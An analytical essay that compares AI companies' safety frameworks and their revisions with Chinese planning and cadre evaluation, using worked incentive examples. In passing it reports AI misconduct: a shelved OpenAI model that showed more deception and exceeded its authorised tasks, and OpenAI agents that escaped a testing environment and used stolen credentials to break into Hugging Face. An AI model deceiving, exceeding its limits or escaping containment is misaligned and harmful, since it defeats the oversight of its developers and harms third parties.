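The labels are easy to dispute, and the disputes matter because companies like to describe loosening a standard as clarifying it. Anthropic called version 2.2 a minor revision, and it did only amend a footnote. But the security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders more generally. Anthropic was right to admit it if it could not yet stop such insiders, but the revision made the standard easier to meet eight days before the company first applied it to a model, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

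Version 3.1 is harder to judge. Some readers had taken "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic explained that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall. AI would probably double researchers' productivity first, since progress also depends on computing power. The clarified threshold would therefore be reached later, which makes it looser for anyone who had relied on the other reading.

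Anthropic also changed how it describes the RSP as a whole. Both version 2.0 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) open by calling the 2023 policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protection. By version 3.0, Anthropic was calling the RSP "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". The policy was always voluntary, but someone reading the first description would expect Anthropic to find it harder to back out.

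Anthropic's log of changes to its safety plan is better than anything Chinese planners publish about their changes to the Outline. Anthropic dates every version, keeps the old ones online and promises to log each change in two places. For versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, it provides a redline, a copy that marks every difference from the previous text. It lists none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which contain the largest changes. A redline of a complete rewrite would be almost unreadable, so a table of old and new commitments would have been more useful.

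### What Anthropic learned from missing its own requirements

Several changes in version 2.0 came from Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance, including a longer interval between tests, adopted after one set of tests finished three days late. Anthropic said the extra days had let its teams draw out the model's abilities better.

Besides the late tests and those that left out basic techniques, Anthropic reported two gaps. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its tests of autonomous ability without updating the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an update. In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the policy's safety margin of a sixfold increase in scale. It could not predict such margins with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts.

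Anthropic amended the policy in three of these four cases. In the other, the case of the missing techniques, it mainly changed its practice. It concluded more generally that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

Each amendment may have been sensible. Requiring a sixfold margin has little point if nobody can measure it. But losing the margin was also a reason for caution, and Anthropic tested less often when it could have compensated by testing more often.

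### The dispute over version 3

Karnofsky defends version 3 partly by pointing out that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He admits that people could easily think the company had bound itself more firmly, and he expected some of them to be upset.

Williams and Freund give version 3 qualified support. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. They also worry that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. In their view, whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other developers react.

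There was some evidence that the old thresholds had become hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. Anthropic supplemented that judgement with a published report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It had already promised such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

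This supports changing the thresholds, but it does little to support dropping the commitment to pause. When in doubt, Anthropic had done the extra work early, and it could have kept doing so under the old policy.

Mowshowitz, the best-known critic, objects on his blog, thezvi, that version 3 of Anthropic's policy "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". He expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but sees flexibility as its fundamental design principle.

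His objection still holds despite Karnofsky's reply. People who are warned that the policy may change can expect revisions, but most of them would not have guessed that Anthropic would drop the central promise before it had ever stopped a model. Some people may have joined the company, or defended it in public, because of that promise. Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so they had no chance to object while it was still a proposal.

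Williams and Freund are right that an honest weak policy is better than a strong one the company secretly expects to break. Honesty is a reason to announce a change to the policy, but it doesn't determine how much notice the company should give or who should have to agree.

### How much a model can change between reviews

How often a company should review its plan depends on how fast its models improve. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, then in an interval of *T* months it grows by a factor of

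2^(*T*/*d*)

If AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in 12 months and about 181-fold (2^7.5) in 30 months, which is about how far into a plan China's mid-term evaluation comes. An economy that grows by 7.5% a year is only about 20% larger after 30 months, so China's planners can wait that long.

METR's figures allow a rough check on the four months. In 2025, METR found that the length of tasks leading models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was twice the earlier rate of progress, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Dividing seven months by that estimate gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, with a range of 2.3 to 5.4. Combining the two figures is a crude inference, because the first covers task length across the industry and the second covers overall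 progress at one company.

| Interval between reviews | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth at 3.5 months | Range from METR's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 181-fold | 380-fold | 48-fold to 7,400-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 11-fold | 4.7-fold to 35-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.2-fold to 5.9-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold to 2.4-fold |

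Even if capability doubles every four months, it grows by less than 2% in three days, so Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 was trivial. The company's remedy, extending the interval between tests from three months to six, was significant because it raises the growth between tests from 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold.

A company can also set its review interval by deciding how much capability may grow between reviews. If capability doubles every *d* months and may grow no more than *G*-fold, the longest safe interval is *d* × log₂ *G* months. A fourfold limit gives an interval of twice the doubling time, which is seven months at METR's central estimate and under five at the fast end. Anthropic's interval of three to six months for its Risk Reports is therefore about right, but Anthropic should aim for four months and not regularly use all six.

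One weakness of the formula is that danger does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model that completes tasks four times as long may be no more dangerous until it can carry out one missing step in making a weapon. Another is that progress comes in jumps. A company that released a much stronger model the week after a review would not face another review for months, so it needs some reviews triggered by events such as a major release.

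### Fixed rules, discretion and an approver

An example shows when it is safe to let a company drop a commitment. Suppose a safeguard prevents 10 units of harm. Keeping it will impose a burden of either 4 or 12 units, with equal chance, and nobody knows which when the company makes the promise. The burden might be high because the safeguard blocks a lot of legitimate research, for instance, or because rivals operate without it.

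| Who decides, and how | Result if the cost is 4 | Result if the cost is 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: a fixed rule always keeps the safeguard | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| Leaders who weigh the harm fully | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Leaders who value the benefit at only 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An outside approver who weighs the harm fully | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The fixed rule is worth 2 on average because it sometimes keeps a safeguard that costs more than the benefit it brings. Well-judged discretion avoids that mistake and is worth 3. But most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. If the leaders count only their own share of that harm, and so value the safeguard's benefit at 3, they will drop it even at the lower cost of 4, and society will get nothing from the promise. An approver who counts all the harm will refuse to let them drop the safeguard when the cost is 4 and agree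 when it is 12, which restores the average value to 3.

Discretion can work even if the leaders undervalue the benefit, which strengthens the argument for flexibility. In this example, they make the right choice in both cases as long as they value the benefit at more than 4, which is less than half its true worth. But outsiders can't observe how highly the leaders value it, and they can't infer it from one decision to drop a safeguard.

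The end of Anthropic's commitment to pause is consistent with both explanations. Karnofsky's explanation is roughly that the cost turned out to be 12. A critic could reply that the leaders valued the benefit at 3. Anthropic's decision in November to hold back new models anyway is some evidence against the critic's view, because a company that put almost no value on safety would be unlikely to do that.

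The approver also has to know the true cost, because leaders who want to drop a safeguard have an incentive to claim that it costs 12. Suppose the approver judges correctly with probability *q*, whichever cost is true. The average result is then ½ × 6*q* − ½ × 2(1 − *q*), or 4*q* − 1. This is better than the fixed rule's 2 only if *q* is above three quarters. An approver who guesses has a *q* of one half and averages 1, so refusing every request would be better.

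The exact figure depends on the example's numbers. With a safeguard whose failure could kill thousands, the benefit would far exceed either cost, and the fixed rule would work better than relying on any approver who ever made a mistake. For most other commitments, it makes sense to allow exceptions if the approver can examine the company's evidence, and to keep the commitment if the evidence is unclear.

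### Scheduled and event-triggered revision

The Chinese procedure and these calculations together suggest different rules for tightening a safety plan and for loosening it. Better models mostly make old safeguards too weak, so a company should be free to tighten its plan or make genuine clarifications at any time, on its own authority. Under this rule, Anthropic would not have had to wait or ask anyone before giving the Trust new powers in version 3.2.

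Loosening a binding commitment should be slower. A reasonable schedule would be:

- The company reviews the whole plan about every four months, together with its Risk Report, and publishes which commitments it thinks need changing.
- Once a year, it may propose to loosen binding commitments. It publishes the old and new wording side by side, with its reasons, at least 30 days before the change would take effect.
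- An approver who does not profit from the company's products, and who can inspect its evidence, decides on each loosening separately.

The separate decisions matter because version 3.0 mixed the two kinds of change. Anthropic introduced Risk Reports and dropped its commitment to pause in the same document, so anyone judging the whole package had to weigh one against the other. The reports did not require dropping the commitment, so an approver could have accepted them at once and asked for better evidence on the rest.

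Some events should trigger a review before the next scheduled one. A new model may do much better on dangerous tasks than the company forecast at its last review. A safeguard may fail, or turn out to have been off, as Anthropic's filters were for its contractors. The company may also find that a commitment is harming safety, as Karnofsky believed the old link between risk findings and pauses did. In the first two cases, the company should restore or strengthen its protection immediately and write the new rule afterwards. In the third, it should ask the approver for an early decision, perhaps within 30 days, since a year is too long to keep a harmful rule.

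Beijing's crises suggest one more kind of revision, a temporary suspension. If an emergency makes a commitment unworkable, the approver could suspend it for 60 days, after which the old wording would return automatically unless the approver renewed the suspension. This puts the burden on those who want to stay outside the plan, whereas Beijing decided for itself when each crisis was over. The plan should not allow anyone to suspend protections against irreversible harm.

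Someone must also decide whether a change counts as loosening, and the company's own description is not a reliable guide. A simple test is whether the new text permits anything that a reasonable reader thought the old text forbade. By that test, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy counts as loosening because it removed whole groups of insiders from the security standard. Version 3.1 probably does too, for readers who had understood the threshold differently. Needing approval for version 3.1 would have inconvenienced Anthropic, since the revision was mostly harmless, but an approver could have dealt with such a small change in a day.

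The most serious objection to these rules is that companies might promise less if commitments are easy to add but hard to remove. China limits this problem by making only some of its targets binding, and a developer could do the same by keeping research projects and experimental methods adjustable. Some companies would still choose weaker binding commitments than they do now. Anthropic's first policy might have contained no promise to pause if its leaders had known they would need someone else's permission to drop it.

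## Enforcing the plan on those who carry it out

Even if nobody may drop a commitment without permission, someone still has to carry it out day to day. The Chinese Communist Party gets officials to do this for a few selected targets by controlling their promotions.

The Party makes appointments in tiers. Oliver Melton, Heilmann's co-author and then a US State Department analyst, described this system in 2015 to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The Party centre appoints and monitors every official from vice-minister and vice-governor upwards, and provincial Party secretaries do the same for the leaders of counties and county-level cities. Superiors give officials a short list of results to achieve, let them choose the methods, and promote or punish them based on the results. Melton called this approach "fire and forget".

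A plan has much less force on its own. Heilmann and Melton found that lower governments have to obey a planning target only if Party documents confirm and stress it. Before the 1990s, plans and promotions were only loosely connected. Even under the eleventh plan, only the binding targets for farmland, energy saving and pollution counted in local officials' evaluations.

### From the Outline to a county leader

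Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, shows how a national target reaches a county:

1. The Outline sets the national binding targets, such as the 20% energy target.
2. The State Council gives each province its share.
3. Chongqing gives every county government six binding targets. Some come from the national plan, and the city sets others to suit the county.
4. The city splits the six into annual targets and checks them each year.
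5. The results count in the evaluation of the county's leaders. Planners also use them to evaluate the plan.

A county that had to cut its energy use per unit of GDP by 20% over five years would need to cut it by about 4.4% a year (0.956⁵ ≈ 0.8). Annual targets matter because a county leader may leave before the plan ends. *Official promotion and extreme environmental regulation* notes that officials who expect to move have little enthusiasm for long-term environmental work, which they compare to "making wedding dresses for others". With annual targets, officials are accountable for part of the work while they are still in the job, but they also have a reason to favour measures that produce results within the year.

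The consequences of missing a target depend on its grade. Wang (2013), in *The Search for Sustainable Legitimacy*, distinguishes soft targets, which local governments may largely treat as they please, from hard targets, which are mandatory. Above both are veto targets, and an official who misses one faces punishment however good the other results are. According to *Empirical analysis of the role of the environmental accountability system*, the central government applied the veto to emission targets in 2007. A 2015 rule went further, barring leaders who missed their energy and emission goals from promotion or important posts.

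A veto makes officials pursue a bad target as hard as a good one. Birth limits had long been subject to a veto, and Wang links this pressure to forced abortions and sterilisations.

Hebei province used the same pressure to cut pollution. In early 2008 the leaders of 30 counties and 30 large firms, which together produced 65% of the province's sulphur dioxide, signed agreements to meet their targets within three years. County leaders who failed would have to resign, and the heads of state-owned firms would lose their jobs. Private firms would have to stop production until they had fixed the problem. Inspectors came every month. The province also provided about 37 million yuan for subsidies, equipment and monitoring, and threatened to withhold land approvals and project money from counties that fell behind. It reported meeting the targets quickly.

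The most useful part of this system may be whom it holds responsible. Under earlier plans, environmental regulators were responsible for environmental targets, but their budgets and jobs depended on the local government, so they could do little if the county leader wanted to keep a polluting factory open. From 2006 the county leader had to meet the target, and Wang's interviewees noticed that planning and land offices that had once ignored the regulators began to cooperate.

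### What the targets changed

Officials did more about pollution after 2006. By Wang's figures, the share of coal power plants with equipment to remove sulphur rose from 10% in 2005 to 86% in 2010. One province had two wastewater treatment plants in 2006 and built more than a hundred by the end of 2010. But these figures only compare before and after, and China might have built some of this anyway as it grew richer.

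A better test needs a comparison group. In late 2005 the central government made cutting sulphur dioxide the main criterion for evaluating city mayors and Party secretaries. *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats* (Chen, Li and Lu, 2018) estimates the effect with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change over the same period so that any trend common to both cancels out. The new criterion significantly reduced both emissions and GDP growth. The slower growth makes the result more convincing, because officials who had only adjusted their pollution figures would have had no reason to give up growth, which the Party also rewarded.

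Cao, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives*, examined officials' behaviour day by day, using air quality data from Chinese cities for 2015 to 2019. A typical target required good or moderate air on a minimum number of days a year, such as 250. In a 365-day year, a city with that target has failed once it has had 116 days of worse air and has succeeded once it has had 250 days of good or moderate air, whatever the air is like for the rest of the year. Officials who miss the target can lose their chance of promotion that year, or even their post, but they gain nothing by exceeding it.

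Cao and colleagues compared a city's air just before and just after the date when it met its target early or became certain to miss it. After a city met its target early, its air got significantly worse. The air improved once failure was certain, apparently because officials who miss by more are more likely to be punished. Sulphur dioxide from individual factories followed the same pattern, which suggests that officials tightened and relaxed their control of local firms. Where pressure for economic growth was stronger, the air worsened more after success and improved less after failure. China had installed automatic monitors by then, and a test for manipulated data found no manipulation.

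Cao and colleagues don't regard the slackening as cheating, because the central government chose to set a minimum and reward nothing above it. That is reasonable if the government wants only 250 good days, but air quality still affects people after that target is met.

Du and Yi note in *Environmental Target and Government Performance in China* that earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether environmental targets work. But the two experiments above suggest that career pressure changes behaviour when the result is easy to measure, as it is with sulphur dioxide or daily air quality. That gives little reason to expect the same effect for a goal like "better safety culture", which is harder to measure.

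### What the pressure costs

Local officials can have up to forty mandatory tasks, some of which conflict. Heilmann and Melton found that most officials know which few really count, such as growth, birth limits and social stability, and feel able to neglect the rest.

Career pressure also encourages work that is easy to count. In the places where Wang interviewed officials, investment in equipment accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the pollution cuts, closing old plants for most of the rest, and stricter enforcement for very little. Officials get credit for building a treatment plant, but running it costs money every day. Some local officials and firms switched their equipment off or secretly reopened closed factories.

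Officials also neglect what nobody measures. Cao and colleagues cite research showing that officials regulated polluters just upstream of water monitoring stations more strictly than those just downstream, because the stations detect only pollution from upstream. Melton told the USCC that local leaders can safely ignore harmful effects the Party doesn't measure, so meeting a target may create a new problem or worsen the one it was meant to solve.

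The scores are less objective than they look, even when the data isn't falsified. Favoured candidates may get posts where the targets are easy, or negotiate more lenient criteria. Heilmann and Melton add that superiors' opinions still matter a great deal, and that an apparently objective score may only justify a choice already made for other reasons.

### A company's power over its own teams

A company may have more direct control over its own staff than Beijing has over a county, even though no company has the authority of the Chinese Communist Party. A chief executive can replace a team's manager, give its computers to someone else and read its test results, all within a week. Wang likens the Party's evaluations to staff reviews in large companies.

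The table lists the main tools. The uses and weaknesses are inferences from the Chinese evidence and from how companies generally work.

| Tool | Possible use for safety | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and dismissal | Dismiss a manager who hides a failed safeguard | Skilled staff can go to a rival |
| Promotion | Refuse it to a manager who misses a binding target | The company may still value successful launches more |
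| Pay | Withhold a bonus | Shares may be worth far more than the bonus |
| Computing budget | Reserve capacity for safety tests, and stop a training run if a team skips them | Leaders can quietly move the capacity to products |
| Blocking a release | Require approval from people outside the product team | Staff may already be using the model inside the company |

An official who falls out with the Party has no rival party to join, whereas a leading AI researcher can probably find another job within weeks. A company therefore can't push its best people as hard as Hebei pushed its county leaders, at least not for a target they consider pointless. This is another reason to keep the list of binding targets short. Pay and promotion don't influence the AI agents that do part of a developer's work, so the company has to control them with permissions and monitoring.

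Computing budgets deserve more attention because they show what a company is willing to give up. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) that the leadership repeatedly turned down the research team's requests for computing power and that the team never received anything close to a fifth. The team could not have met its goals by working harder, so a company that holds a team to a target should also publish the resources it gave that team.

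The company should make safety the responsibility of the managers whose decisions affect it, as China learned to do with environmental protection after 2005. If only the safeguards team is responsible, it will have to ask for favours from managers who have other priorities, as China's environmental regulators once did. The heads of training and product should each have some of the binding safety targets, perhaps three or four, in their own performance reviews. The safeguards team should not depend on those managers for its budget or promotions.

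The targets should also apply every day. A company that required filters on only 330 days a year would encourage the slackening that Cao and colleagues found. It could instead make one manager responsible for keeping the filters on and have someone else check them every month, as Hebei's inspectors did. A monthly check that covered contractors would probably have caught the lapse in Anthropic's filters within a month or two.

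### Pay and promotion

Companies seldom publish how they appraise their staff, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind link pay and promotion to safety goals. After serious breaches of its systems, Microsoft, which also develops AI models, promised in *Security above all else* (2024) to base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress with its cybersecurity plans. It later added security to all employees' performance reviews. These incentives could help protect a model's weights from theft, but they do not reward anyone for checking whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

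How pay is linked to safety matters more than whether it is linked at all. Suppose a product manager expects a bonus of $200,000 and can earn another $30,000 by launching a month early without a required safety test. If safety counts for 10% of the $200,000 bonus, getting caught costs $20,000, so skipping the test pays even if the company is certain to notice. If getting caught cancels the whole bonus, including the extra $30,000, as a Chinese veto would, skipping the test pays only if the chance of getting caught is below about 13% (30 ÷ 230).

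Employees' shares complicate this because they can reward an early launch, whatever the appraisal system rewards. An employee with $2 million in company shares gains $20,000 if an early launch raises the company's value by 1%. Staff therefore have a reason to raise the company's value even without a binding target, roughly as Chinese officials have a reason to pursue growth without one. A company could counter this by making the heads of training and product forfeit some shares if they miss a binding safety target.

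A veto also gives people a strong reason to hide failures. The company should apply it to anyone who conceals a lapse or deliberately skips a safeguard, and treat honest mistakes much more gently if the team reports them promptly. Otherwise it will repeat the problem Karnofsky saw in Anthropic's old policy, under which staff knew the consequences a bad finding would have.

Companies in other industries have tied bonuses to poor measures of safety. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed eleven people. Transocean, which owned the rig, still told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety and counted this towards its executives' bonuses. Its measures included the rate of recorded injuries, which can fall even in a year with a disaster. After a public outcry, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. An AI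 developer would make the same mistake if it rewarded managers for a low number of reported incidents, since the dangerous failures are likely to be rare.

The US Government Accountability Office, in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), found only two studies of whether safety rewards changed how readily workers reported injuries, and neither found an effect. Several experts it consulted still worried that rewards for low injury rates discourage reporting. Two studies can't settle the question, so a developer would be safer rewarding completed tests and promptly reported faults.

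### The model OpenAI held back

Blocking a release is a company's most powerful tool, and OpenAI used it in 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

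This is better evidence than any sentence in a safety framework, because an internal standard stopped a product shortly before its launch, when the team had done most of the work and the company had most to lose. It also shows that OpenAI can enforce standards on dangers other than the three its Preparedness Framework tracks, since deception is not one of those three. In November the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

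But the decision may have been easier than it looks. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so caution served the company's commercial interest too. Similarly, Heilmann and Melton found that local governments cooperated most readily when they could close a polluting factory without losing tax revenue or jobs. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

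The case also doesn't prove that the standard binds OpenAI's leaders. They may have agreed with the test results, in which case nobody had to overrule them. A harder case would be a model that serves millions of customers well but could help a few of them make a pathogen, just after a rival has released something better. Jain's team might still object, but the leaders could release the model anyway.

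## Holding the leadership to its own plan

Cadre evaluation would not have helped Saachi Jain if OpenAI's leaders had wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra over her objection. The argument has four steps:

1. Cadre evaluation makes a target binding because somebody above the official can promote or punish that official.
2. The Party centre has nobody above it, and it can change its own priorities.
3. So the evaluation that binds a county leader to a target can't bind the centre to it.
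4. An AI company's chief executive and board are in the centre's position, because they control both the safety plan and the careers of those who carry it out.

If all four steps hold, a company that copied the Chinese cycle would gain more control over its teams without committing its leaders to anything. It might even abandon a safeguard faster, since staff who depend on the leaders for promotion have more reason to go along with the decision.

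China's birth limits are an example of the second step. For years, local officials who allowed too many births could fail their whole evaluation. In October 2015, the Central Committee decided to end the one-child policy, at the same meeting where it approved its proposal for the thirteenth plan. No county leader could have made that decision. It was a good decision, and it shows why planners should be able to change course, but the centre could have dropped a pollution limit in much the same way.

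The fourth step is the weakest. A company's leaders answer to shareholders, courts and governments they don't control, so it is at least possible to give somebody authority over them.

### What holds the Party centre back

Publishing its targets constrains the Chinese government somewhat, because missing one is embarrassing, though less so when the government also produces the figures and controls most of the press. It can also decline to set a target. In May 2020, with the pandemic disrupting the economy, the premier announced that there would be no growth target for the year.

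The legislature votes on a change to the plan only after the Party's leadership has agreed to it, so the vote mostly adds delay and publicity.

Reputation may matter more, though it is hard to measure. The centre has to bargain with the same provinces every five years. If it raised Guangdong's energy target whenever the province did well, or excused provinces that did nothing, the provinces would not take the next round of targets seriously. This gives the centre a reason to stick to agreed targets. Reputation does much less to protect people who live downstream of a factory, because they have no part in the bargaining.

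Reputation probably constrains AI companies more than it constrains China's leadership, since the companies' customers and staff can leave and the press can criticise them freely. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's old commitment to pause had given it more reason not to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. But Anthropic could avoid those consequences by withdrawing the promise first. It lost some people's trust when it did so, and it now risks less embarrassment if it deploys such a model.

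### Trustees and boards

Anthropic and OpenAI have each placed a body above their management. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would elect their own successors, although Anthropic had chosen the first ones. The Trust elects some of the company's directors and is meant to elect a majority eventually. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

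OpenAI's equivalent is the Safety and Security Committee. Its members sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were dealt with.

| Body | Who appoints its members | Can it stop a revision of the safety framework? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
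| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | No, the board only has to consult it | Only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on comparison with rivals |
| Anthropic's board | The Trust and the shareholders | Yes | Yes, in the same case, and otherwise by overruling the chief executive |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leaders | No | No, it makes recommendations and the leaders decide |
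| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Probably, by going through the board | Yes, it can delay one |

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the trustees regular briefings and the ability to request outside reviews, but no new veto. A trustee who learned that a model was too dangerous would still normally have to persuade the chief executive or the board.

The trustees have a veto only when Anthropic concedes that the industry's models pose a high risk but wants to go ahead, largely because its own models add little to that risk. In that case, Anthropic must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

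A veto makes sense here, but Anthropic itself decides whether its argument depends on the comparison with rivals. Williams and Freund saw a similar problem in one option Anthropic rejected, which was to keep the promise to pause and use the exception for reckless rivals. That would have given the company a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Under the present rule, the company avoids the veto if it concludes that its models are low-risk in absolute terms and leaves its rivals out of the argument.

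The Trust's power to choose directors is stronger but slow. If the board dropped a safeguard, the trustees could replace the directors responsible and the new board could restore the safeguard, but by then the company might have been selling the model without it for months.

Anthropic could fix much of this by changing a few words in the policy to require the Trust's consent, not just consultation, for any revision that loosens a binding commitment. The trustees don't profit from the company's products and can now get independent advice on its evidence, so they come close to the outside approver that such decisions need. The policy would also have to require their consent for changes to this rule. Otherwise the board could delete the rule by the ordinary procedure and then drop the safeguard.

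Anthropic already treats chief executives as a possible danger in one respect. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that developers restrict every insider's ability to get around the rules on using them, "up to and including the company's CEO". These controls might stop a chief executive from secretly misusing a model, but they wouldn't stop one from openly proposing a weaker policy.

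### OpenAI's board in practice

OpenAI's directors have overruled the company's management once, in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Any director who considers using the committee's power will remember what happened, although the dispute wasn't about a particular release and delaying one is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive.

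OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* could help the board check the leaders' decisions about releases. For each model it covers, the company documents why the remaining risk is acceptable and what conditions might invalidate that reasoning. A committee that read this document before a launch could check six months later whether any of those conditions had arisen.

OpenAI's leaders have been fairly relaxed about keeping the framework up to date. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the "Critical" level of danger, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its Astra model was close to that level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's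 *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached it. The announcement still linked to the 2025 framework.

The expectation wasn't a promise, and OpenAI did require stronger safeguards for Astra. But the new rules should have come before the model they were meant for, and a board committee could have insisted on that.

Leaders can also weaken a safety plan without changing its text. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Whoever is right, reorganising a team is an ordinary management decision that a rule about revising the framework would not cover.

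### When going first doesn't help

Even a board with full powers might hesitate to impose a safeguard that competitors lack. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra requires about 20% more computing. A rival without it could charge less for a similar model or put the savings into training. If dangerous users then moved to the rival, OpenAI would have lost customers without making anyone safer.

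Suppose two companies sell similar models, and people who want to misuse one will choose whichever is less protected. Misuse causes 10 units of harm if either model lacks a safeguard, and 2 if both have it. The safeguard costs a company 3 units if it adopts it alone and 1 if both adopt it, because then neither loses customers to the other. The table shows the company's own cost plus the total harm.

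| | Rival adopts the safeguard | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts it | 2 + 1 = 3 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Company doesn't | 10 | 10 |

A company that cares about all the harm should adopt the safeguard if its rival will, and not otherwise. If the rival adopts it with probability *p*, the expected total harm from adopting is 3*p* + 13(1 − *p*), or 13 − 10*p*. That is below 10 when *p* is above 0.3, so in this example the company should go first if it thinks the rival is more than 30% likely to follow. With three rivals who must all follow, each would need to be about 67% likely to follow (0.67³ ≈ 0.3, if they decide independently).

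A more selfish company, one that counts less than an eighth of the harm as its own loss, will go without the safeguard even when its rival has adopted it. So agreements that depend on what others do can help careful companies coordinate, but they won't get a careless company to adopt the safeguard.

The example also depends on dangerous users being able to switch to another company. That is plausible for someone seeking help with a weapon, and for a spy who will steal whichever company's weights are easiest to reach. It doesn't hold for accidents inside a company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Better containment at OpenAI would have prevented this regardless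 of what its rivals were doing. Containment can still put a company at a competitive disadvantage, but the company can't claim that containing its own agents would be pointless.

### Clauses about competitors

All three companies have written competition into their frameworks. The table uses the 2025 versions for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Framework | When the clause applies | What it means for the company |
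|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its rivals at the top level can show that they are safe | It must delay until it can contain the risk or match its rivals |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards in that area, under three conditions |
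| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | It may not adopt its own protocols either |

OpenAI's conditions are that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise, that the company publicly acknowledges the change, and that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest, since it doesn't specify how many others must adopt similar protocols or how similar those must be. Anthropic's clauses instead tighten its obligations. The company had already allowed for competition when it turned its strongest safeguards into recommendations for the industry.

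Critics reply that such clauses let each company excuse the others. When OpenAI published its version, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI's third condition offers some protection against this, because two companies that must each stay safer than the other can't keep using each other as a reason to loosen. But a single careless developer can still lead the rest to loosen. If two companies have protections that score 8 points and a third releases a model that scores 3, the first two could both drop to 4 and remain more protective than the third. Each would argue that overall risk had hardly changed, because dangerous users already had the third model.

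OpenAI's rivals also affect its decisions in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and their safeguards. Because this is part of an ordinary assessment, OpenAI doesn't have to confirm anything rigorously or tell the public.

There are good reasons for the clauses. Anthropic argues that careful developers who fall behind lose their ability to do safety research, and a company that promised to keep every safeguard whatever happened might break the promise later. But each company decides for itself when its clause applies. It has a reason to believe the worst about its competitors' safeguards, or to decide that its own lead has disappeared, in which case Anthropic's promise to delay lapses. An outside evaluator that works with several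 developers could judge this more fairly.

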